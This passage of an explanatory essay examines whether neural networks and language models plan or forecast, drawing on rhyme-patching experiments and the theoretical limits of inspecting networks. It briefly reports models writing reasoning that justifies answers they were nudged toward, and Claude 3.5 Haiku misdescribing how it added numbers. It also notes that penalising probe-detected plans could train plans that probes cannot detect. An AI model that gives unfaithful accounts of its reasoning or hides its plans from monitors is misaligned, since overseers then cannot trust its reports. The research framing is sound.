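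In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break did much better than probes at the tokens that followed. In Gemma-3, its lead over a probe at the next token grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. The rhyming word was about eight tokens away, a distance at which probes on ordinary text did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Judging by this evidence alone, all three large models seem to have chosen a rhyme by the time they reach the line break.

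The researchers then patched activations between pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "silent doom" and "silent dread". While the model continued the "doom" version, they replaced its activations at one token with those from the "dread" version. In one successful case, the second line then ended in "a creaking bed". The table shows how often the model switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the activations in every layer at that token.

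| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used information at the line break to choose its rhyme. Patching a single layer there changed the rhyme in up to 63% of cases. In the early layers, patching the last word changed the rhyme and patching the line break did not. This reversed around layer 30, so the model must copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break at about that point. Five attention heads do most of the copying. Changing only what these heads carried between the two tokens switched the rhyme 57% of the time.

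In the other models, the information at the line break was decodable but had almost no effect on the rhyme. Attention gathers information from nearby tokens, so a line break can encode the sound of the previous word even if no later computation uses it.

The patch at the line break left the original rhyme word in place, so a model that drew on both might have followed the word. The near-zero figures therefore show that the line break cannot override the word, which makes a large role for the line break unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. The patching experiments also used only five pairs of prompts, which already included the first few words of the second line, and measured only the final rhyme. For Gemma-3-27B, they show forward planning but do not test backward planning.

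### Why the findings differ

Size explains only part of the disagreement. Larger models generally showed more planning in these studies, but Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B, does not use the line break. Maar and colleagues could also steer the much smaller Gemma2 9B at the line break almost as well as at the last word. Ma and Rui do not know why Gemma-3-27B differs. Unlike the other two families, Gemma models process the comma and the line break as separate tokens, but so do the smaller Gemma-3 models, which don't use the line break.

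The choice of features matters too. Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing back from a finished line. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, had no such tool for four open models with up to 2.6 billion weights, and instead picked features by the words they promote. Adding one of these features at the line break put its word at the start of the new line rather than the end. In one model, a feature for "around" made it the first word in 703 of 720 lines, typically giving lines like "Around the beach he soon found out", which kept the poem's original rhyme with "about". Features chosen this way may simply make the model produce their word as soon as possible. In one of the models, adding a different feature raised the measured effect from 3.5 times the baseline to 33,860 times.

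Jacopin therefore also ran a test that needs no features. In Gemma 2 2B, replacing all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme produced that rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines (0.9%), compared with 4 without the replacement. The experiment could have detected a rate of 1.4%. The result agrees with Nainani and colleagues' finding that the same model improvised its couplet, and a poor choice of features is unlikely to explain the failure to find planning at the line break.

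Most of these experiments look for a plan at a particular token, but a plan doesn't need to be stored in one place, because a language model can use the activations from all earlier tokens when it produces each new one. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line from every token of the second, though they usually affect the choice of word only towards the end of the second line. In the four couplets the researchers examined, these heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering.

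A model that can look back like this doesn't have to choose a rhyme in advance. When it gets to the last word of the second line, it can check what the first line ended with and pick a word that rhymes. The first line's last word has already appeared, so representing its sound doesn't in itself represent anything about the future. Changing that sound will change the rhyme in any model that rhymes at all, so steering at the end of the first line works in many models but is weak evidence of planning.

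Looking back does not rule out planning either. A model could look back at "grab it" before every word, work out again that "rabbit" would be a good ending, and choose the next word to suit it. It would then have no stored plan at the line break for a patch to change. The test for planning is whether the words in the middle depend on a specific later word. Editing "rabbit" in Haiku showed this dependence, as did editing "accountant" in the larger Qwen models, over a distance of one word.

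### Planning a word and forecasting an event

When a language model writes a poem, its actions are words. The transition function is trivial, because adding "rabbit" to a text always produces the same text with "rabbit" at the end. The model can therefore plan a rhyme without knowing how anything outside the text would respond. It also has to know which phrases can lead naturally to which words, which is harder, but it can learn that from recorded text.

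Haiku's couplet shows look-ahead, but less clearly shows planning in the sense of comparing predicted results. Two endings were active at once, and suppressing one let the other take over, much like the competing routes in the Sokoban network. Nobody has shown that the model generated a line for each ending and compared the two. It may have produced "rabbit" simply because rabbits are associated with carrots. The "green" feature also responds to the word "green" in many other contexts, so its activity alone does not show that the word will be written later.

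Language models also act as agents that run programs and send messages, and their next input then depends on how the world responds. An explicit forecast of the effects of deleting a file, for example, would have to include what will stop working. The experiments on rhymes, articles and code don't test for this kind of forecast. A model could plan its sentences well without forecasting what its commands would do, and the reverse is also possible.

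Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can include a forecast, such as "if I delete this file, the tests will fail". Later tokens can draw on that sentence, so the forecast can affect the answer. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) found that written reasoning helped models follow instructions that require planning. The researchers also took activations recorded while models read the prompt in successful runs and copied them into runs that had failed without written reasoning. This repaired planning failures less often than a similar swap repaired failures of precision, which suggests that part of the benefit arises during the writing. But a written forecast does not always influence the answer. Maar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models often wrote reasoning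 that justified it, so the answer had shaped the reasoning. Explanations given afterwards can also mislead. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one, but Lindsey and colleagues found that it had combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separately computed last digit. Researchers can test whether a written forecast affects a model's decision by editing the forecast and checking whether the decision changes as predicted.

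## Why inspection cannot always settle the question

Better tools may settle some of the open questions about Leela and the language models, such as whether they compare alternatives. But some obstacles would remain even with perfect tools, because they come from logic or from the amount of computing a complete check would need.

### Two programs for one policy

This short Python program stores the best policy for the maze with two boxes as a table:

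```
policy = {"S": "left", "L": "go on", "R": "go on"}

def table(place):
    return policy[place]
```

A second program contains a model of the maze and works out the action each time:

```
leads_to = {"S": {"left": "L", "right": "R"},
            "L": {"go on": "X"},
            "R": {"go on": "Y"}}
reward = {"X": 10, "Y": 1}

def value(place):
    if place in reward:
        return reward[place]
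    return max(value(p) for p in leads_to[place].values())

def planner(place):
    moves = leads_to[place]
    return max(moves, key=lambda m: value(moves[m]))
```

At S, the planner traces both routes, compares 10 with 1, and returns "left". The two programs return the same action in all three places where the mouse has to choose, so a test that only supplies a place and reads the action can't tell them apart. Whether a program forecasts therefore depends on its steps, not on its function (which output it gives for each input).

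Behavioural tests reveal more when they cover a wider range of inputs. If both programs also received a notice of what each box holds, the small table would fail because three entries would no longer be enough. But a larger table with an entry for every possible notice would match the planner again, as Block's list of conversations would match a person. The planner also takes slightly longer to answer, but adding a pause to the table would hide that difference.

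Anyone who reads the code can see the difference. A trained network has no readable code, so it matters whether some general method could always determine if it models cause and effect.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Henry Gordon Rice proved the best-known limit on such methods in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. For any program p, let φ_p be the function it computes, which is undefined on inputs where p runs forever. Let C be a set of functions that contains φ_p for some programs p but not all. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program p, whether φ_p is in C.

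Suppose an algorithm could recognise every program that squares numbers. Given any program a and input i, someone could write a new program that takes a number n, runs a on i, ignores the result, and returns n². The new program squares numbers only if a stops on i. We could therefore use the algorithm to determine whether any given program stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program and input, so no algorithm can recognise every program that squares numbers.

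Rice's theorem does not cover forecasting, because the table and the planner compute the same function but only the planner forecasts. Forecasting can still be shown undecidable by the same method. A new program can run a on i, ignore the result, and then choose a move with the planner. It forecasts only if a stops, so no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it ever forecasts. It is still possible to answer the question for particular programs, such as the two above.

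Neither argument applies to a trained network, because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each output and then stops. It also has a finite number of possible inputs, since computers store numbers with limited precision and language models accept a limited length of text. In principle, researchers could run it on every input and record every activation.

In practice, nobody can test a language model on every input. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Some methods reason about many inputs at once, but they are limited too. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) considers whether any permitted input leads to a particular kind of output. In a common type of network, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or outputs zero otherwise. Once we know which units output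 zero, the rest is easy to check, but n units allow up to 2^n combinations. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and it is NP-hard even for networks with one layer.

That result concerns the worst cases, and the networks people train may be easier cases. But even a complete record of a network's activations would have no labels showing which of them are forecasts.

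### Programs scrambled on purpose

Cryptographers have studied how well someone can hide a program's workings from a person who has all its code. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to understand. Ideally, the new version would reveal nothing except what people could learn by running it. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can do this for all programs.

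*On Secure and Usable Program Obfuscation* (2017) describes a weaker standard called indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs compute the same function and have a similar size and running time, no efficient method can tell their obfuscated versions apart noticeably better than by guessing. In 2021, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve this under well-studied cryptographic assumptions.

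Someone could pad the table with useless steps until it was as long and slow as the planner, then obfuscate both. No feasible inspection could then reveal which program had been the planner. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) mentions a simple but very slow obfuscator, which lists all circuits of a given size that compute the same function and outputs the first in a fixed order. It would turn the table and the planner into the same circuit, leaving no difference to find. A fast obfuscator can't search through all those circuits, so its two outputs may still work differently in a way that nobody can detect.

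Full access to a program's code therefore does not guarantee that anyone can work out how it works. Trained networks may be easier to understand because nobody deliberately scrambled them, and training usually doesn't reward a network for disguising its steps. In the Sokoban player, for example, individual channels encoded its routes. But this could change if developers penalised a network whenever a probe detected a plan, because this would also reward plans that the probe can't detect.

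Barak's result offers little reassurance here. *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* (2024) points out that the proof uses functions specially built to reveal their internal state, which practical programs are unlikely to do. The condition on size is more helpful, because a complete table for chess would be far too large to build, so a program that fits on a computer can't be such a table in disguise.

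### Many explanations of one small network

Even when nobody has hidden how a program works, the evidence may fit several explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first looked for circuits, here meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest is removed, and found 85. They then tried to label each unit in a circuit with a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent labellings each, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

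The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for units that stood for their intermediate steps. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and these have different intermediate steps. A match was perfect if swapping the units' activations between inputs always produced the output the algorithm required. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

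Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of these networks had exactly one perfect match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to about four operations. Although these networks are tiny, this suggests that programs that perform many tasks may have fewer rival explanations.

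Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found similar ambiguity in language models answering two-step questions. For example, to reach the answer "Scar" to a question about *The Lion King*, a model first had to identify the main character, Simba. Copying in the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question "who is the main character?" often made a model answer "Simba" instead. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Across three models, the whole group changed the model's preference in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

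Different circuits can implement the same algorithm. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a task that involved copying a token from earlier in the text. Circuits found with common tokens had different connections from those found with rare tokens, but both kinds worked about equally well on common and rare tokens. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices an analyst has to make and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

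We could conclude that a network forecasts if all the good explanations of it agreed that it does, even if they differed on other details. For example, three maps of a Sokoban network could assign its routes to different channels and still agree that it represents routes and uses them. Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic view, on which several explanations are acceptable if they help people predict and control the network. That may be enough for an engineer, but it doesn't settle whether the network forecasts if one of the explanations contains a forecast and another doesn't.

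### Matching any network to any algorithm

Researchers often use a map to translate a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, one of which might stand for a step in an algorithm. The map must be reversible, so that researchers can change a number and translate the list back into activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any network that does a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task.

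Suppose a mouse at S can see the rewards in both boxes, and a network picks the side with the larger one. The proposed algorithm first forecasts the reward for going left, F, and then compares it with the reward on the right. With 10 on the left and 1 on the right, the mouse goes left. If someone replaces F with its value from a run with 0 on the left and 1 on the right, it should go right. Even if the network only recalls a stored answer for each pair of rewards, a map can make it pass this test:

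1. Every pair of rewards produces different activations, so the map can translate them into numbers each of which, on its own, identifies the pair.
2. The researcher calls one of these numbers F. Anyone who knows the code can read the left-hand reward from it.
3. Copying F from the second run into the first creates a combination that never occurs normally, with F identifying the pair (0, 1) and the other numbers identifying (10, 1).
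4. The map is free to translate this new combination into any unused activations, so it picks some that make the network output "right".

The map can do the same for every other swap. The match is then perfect even if the network computes no forecast, because the map itself contains the algorithm's answers to the swaps.

The theorem requires a countable set of inputs, a network large enough to fit the algorithm's steps, and correct outputs on the task. Each layer must also keep different inputs distinct and be able to lead to every possible output. The last two conditions can fail in real networks, though Sutter and colleagues argue that they often hold closely enough.

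The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. In one experiment, a language model had to choose which of two names correctly completed a sentence, and the algorithm's intermediate step was to work out the names' order. With a complex enough map, the match between model and algorithm was almost perfect even when the model's weights were random. With linear maps, which only combine activations by weighted sums, the match improved roughly as the model learned the task.

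Philosophers have long had a similar worry about what counts as running a program. In 1996, David Chalmers discussed whether even a rock could count as implementing every simple automaton. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that a network matched to an algorithm by a complicated map implements it in a minimal sense, but denies that this explains much. A good explanation should predict what the network will do with new inputs. For example, a child who compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by judging whether the two items are the same should also cope when arrows replace the faces.

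Sutter and colleagues' results support this reply. When they tested a map on sentences with names it had not been trained on, it failed. Using simple maps also helps, because they have little room to contain the answers. The Sokoban evidence meets both standards, since Bush and colleagues used small linear probes and edited plans in levels built for the purpose. But nobody has a principled rule for how complex a map may be. Networks may store some information in forms that linear maps miss, and even a linear map sometimes matched the algorithm more accurately than the network performed the task.

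### Whether the test assumes its conclusion

Researchers often conclude that an agent has a world model because it responds consistently when they edit what they take to be that model. In a footnote to their theorem on goals, Richens and colleagues object that this amounts to assuming the agent acts well under interventions. By Richens and Everitt's theorem, that is nearly the same as assuming it has a causal model, so the argument risks being circular.

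The objection works against someone who merely assumes that the agent will respond consistently, but an experimenter can test whether it does. Ma and Rui could read a rhyme at the line break in several language models, but changing it there had almost no effect in three of them. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero cut a model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from questions about other cities changed almost nothing, which gave no sign that the neurons carried information about a particular city. Because such tests can fail, passing one is evidence, and the theorem linking good responses to causal knowledge then strengthens the conclusion. However, editing a few variables gives evidence for only a small part of a causal model.

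The reasoning is circular if researchers use the same responses both to choose which activations represent something and to confirm that choice. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to make the edits have the desired effects, so success on the training examples would do little to confirm the maps. Bush and colleagues trained their probes only to read the plan and then used them to edit it, so the edits could easily have failed.

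Consistent responses to edits of the current state, as in the Othello experiments, are not enough to establish a world model. Assuming that they are is a more common mistake, which the two maze programs illustrate. If someone changes the variable `place` from S to L just before either program chooses, the program returns "go on", which is the right action in L. The table passes this test although it has no information about where actions lead. Telling the programs apart requires editing the consequences of actions. Swapping the destinations of L and R in the planner makes it go right at S, while the table has no destinations to swap.

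Richens and colleagues recover transition probabilities from an agent's choices, without interpreting its activations. They note that with a trained probe, it may be unclear whether the model is in the agent, the probe or both. They put the same kinds of question to every agent and use only its choices, so the probabilities can't come from the procedure itself. But the procedure includes the calculation that turns choices into probabilities, so it can't show that the agent performs such a calculation.

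### When a search finds nothing

Failing to find a forecast in a network is weaker evidence than finding one, because every search begins with an idea of what to look for. The first linear probes for Othello discs did badly because they looked for black and white. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that a search for a chosen algorithm can't discover one that nobody specified. Networks can also be described in terms other than circuits. Barez and colleagues mention that researchers in the 1990s grouped the activations of recurrent networks into states and described each network as a machine that moves between them. A search could therefore miss a forecast that is visible only under a different description or occurs only on rare inputs.

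A failed search is stronger evidence that a network does not forecast if the search usually finds forecasting where it exists. The table shows the probability that a network forecasts after a search has found nothing, assuming that the network was as likely to forecast as not before the search and that the search never raises a false alarm.

| Chance of finding a forecast that exists | Probability of forecasting after a failed search |
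|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 95% | 5% |

Researchers can estimate the first column by testing their method on networks whose workings they know. Makou and colleagues did something similar when they found no real difference between their circuits. They trained small transformers to copy an answer from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these transformers, ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the method detected the difference. A check for forecasting could use networks with a built-in planner, though these might be easier to search than networks that learned to plan by themselves.

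Showing that a network doesn't forecast requires accounting for every step from input to action, for all the inputs the claim covers, and finding that no step represents the result of a possible action. For the maze table, one line of code provides this account. Explanations of large networks usually leave out part of the computation, and the missing part could include a forecast. If the explanation is a set of simple rules, the rules must match the network's internal steps as well as its actions, because the table and the planner choose the same actions by different steps.

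Training cannot guarantee that a program does not forecast. The Sokoban network learned to forecast even though it was trained only on rewards. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent whose goals cover only the next step does not need a world model, but such an agent could still have one.

The number of layers in a network limits how many steps it can carry out one after another, so its architecture can guarantee that it doesn't simulate more than a certain number of moves in sequence. But Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a Sokoban network that runs through its nine layers only once per move, and predicting one move ahead may take far fewer layers. A language model can also carry out many more steps than it has layers by writing down intermediate results and reading them back.

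For a small enough problem, engineers could record a trained network's action in every situation in a table and use the table instead. Looking up an action would involve no forecasting, even if the network had used forecasting to choose it. For chess, such a table would be impossibly large. Replacing a chess search program with a compact network would not guarantee that forecasting had been eliminated, because the network may itself look ahead.
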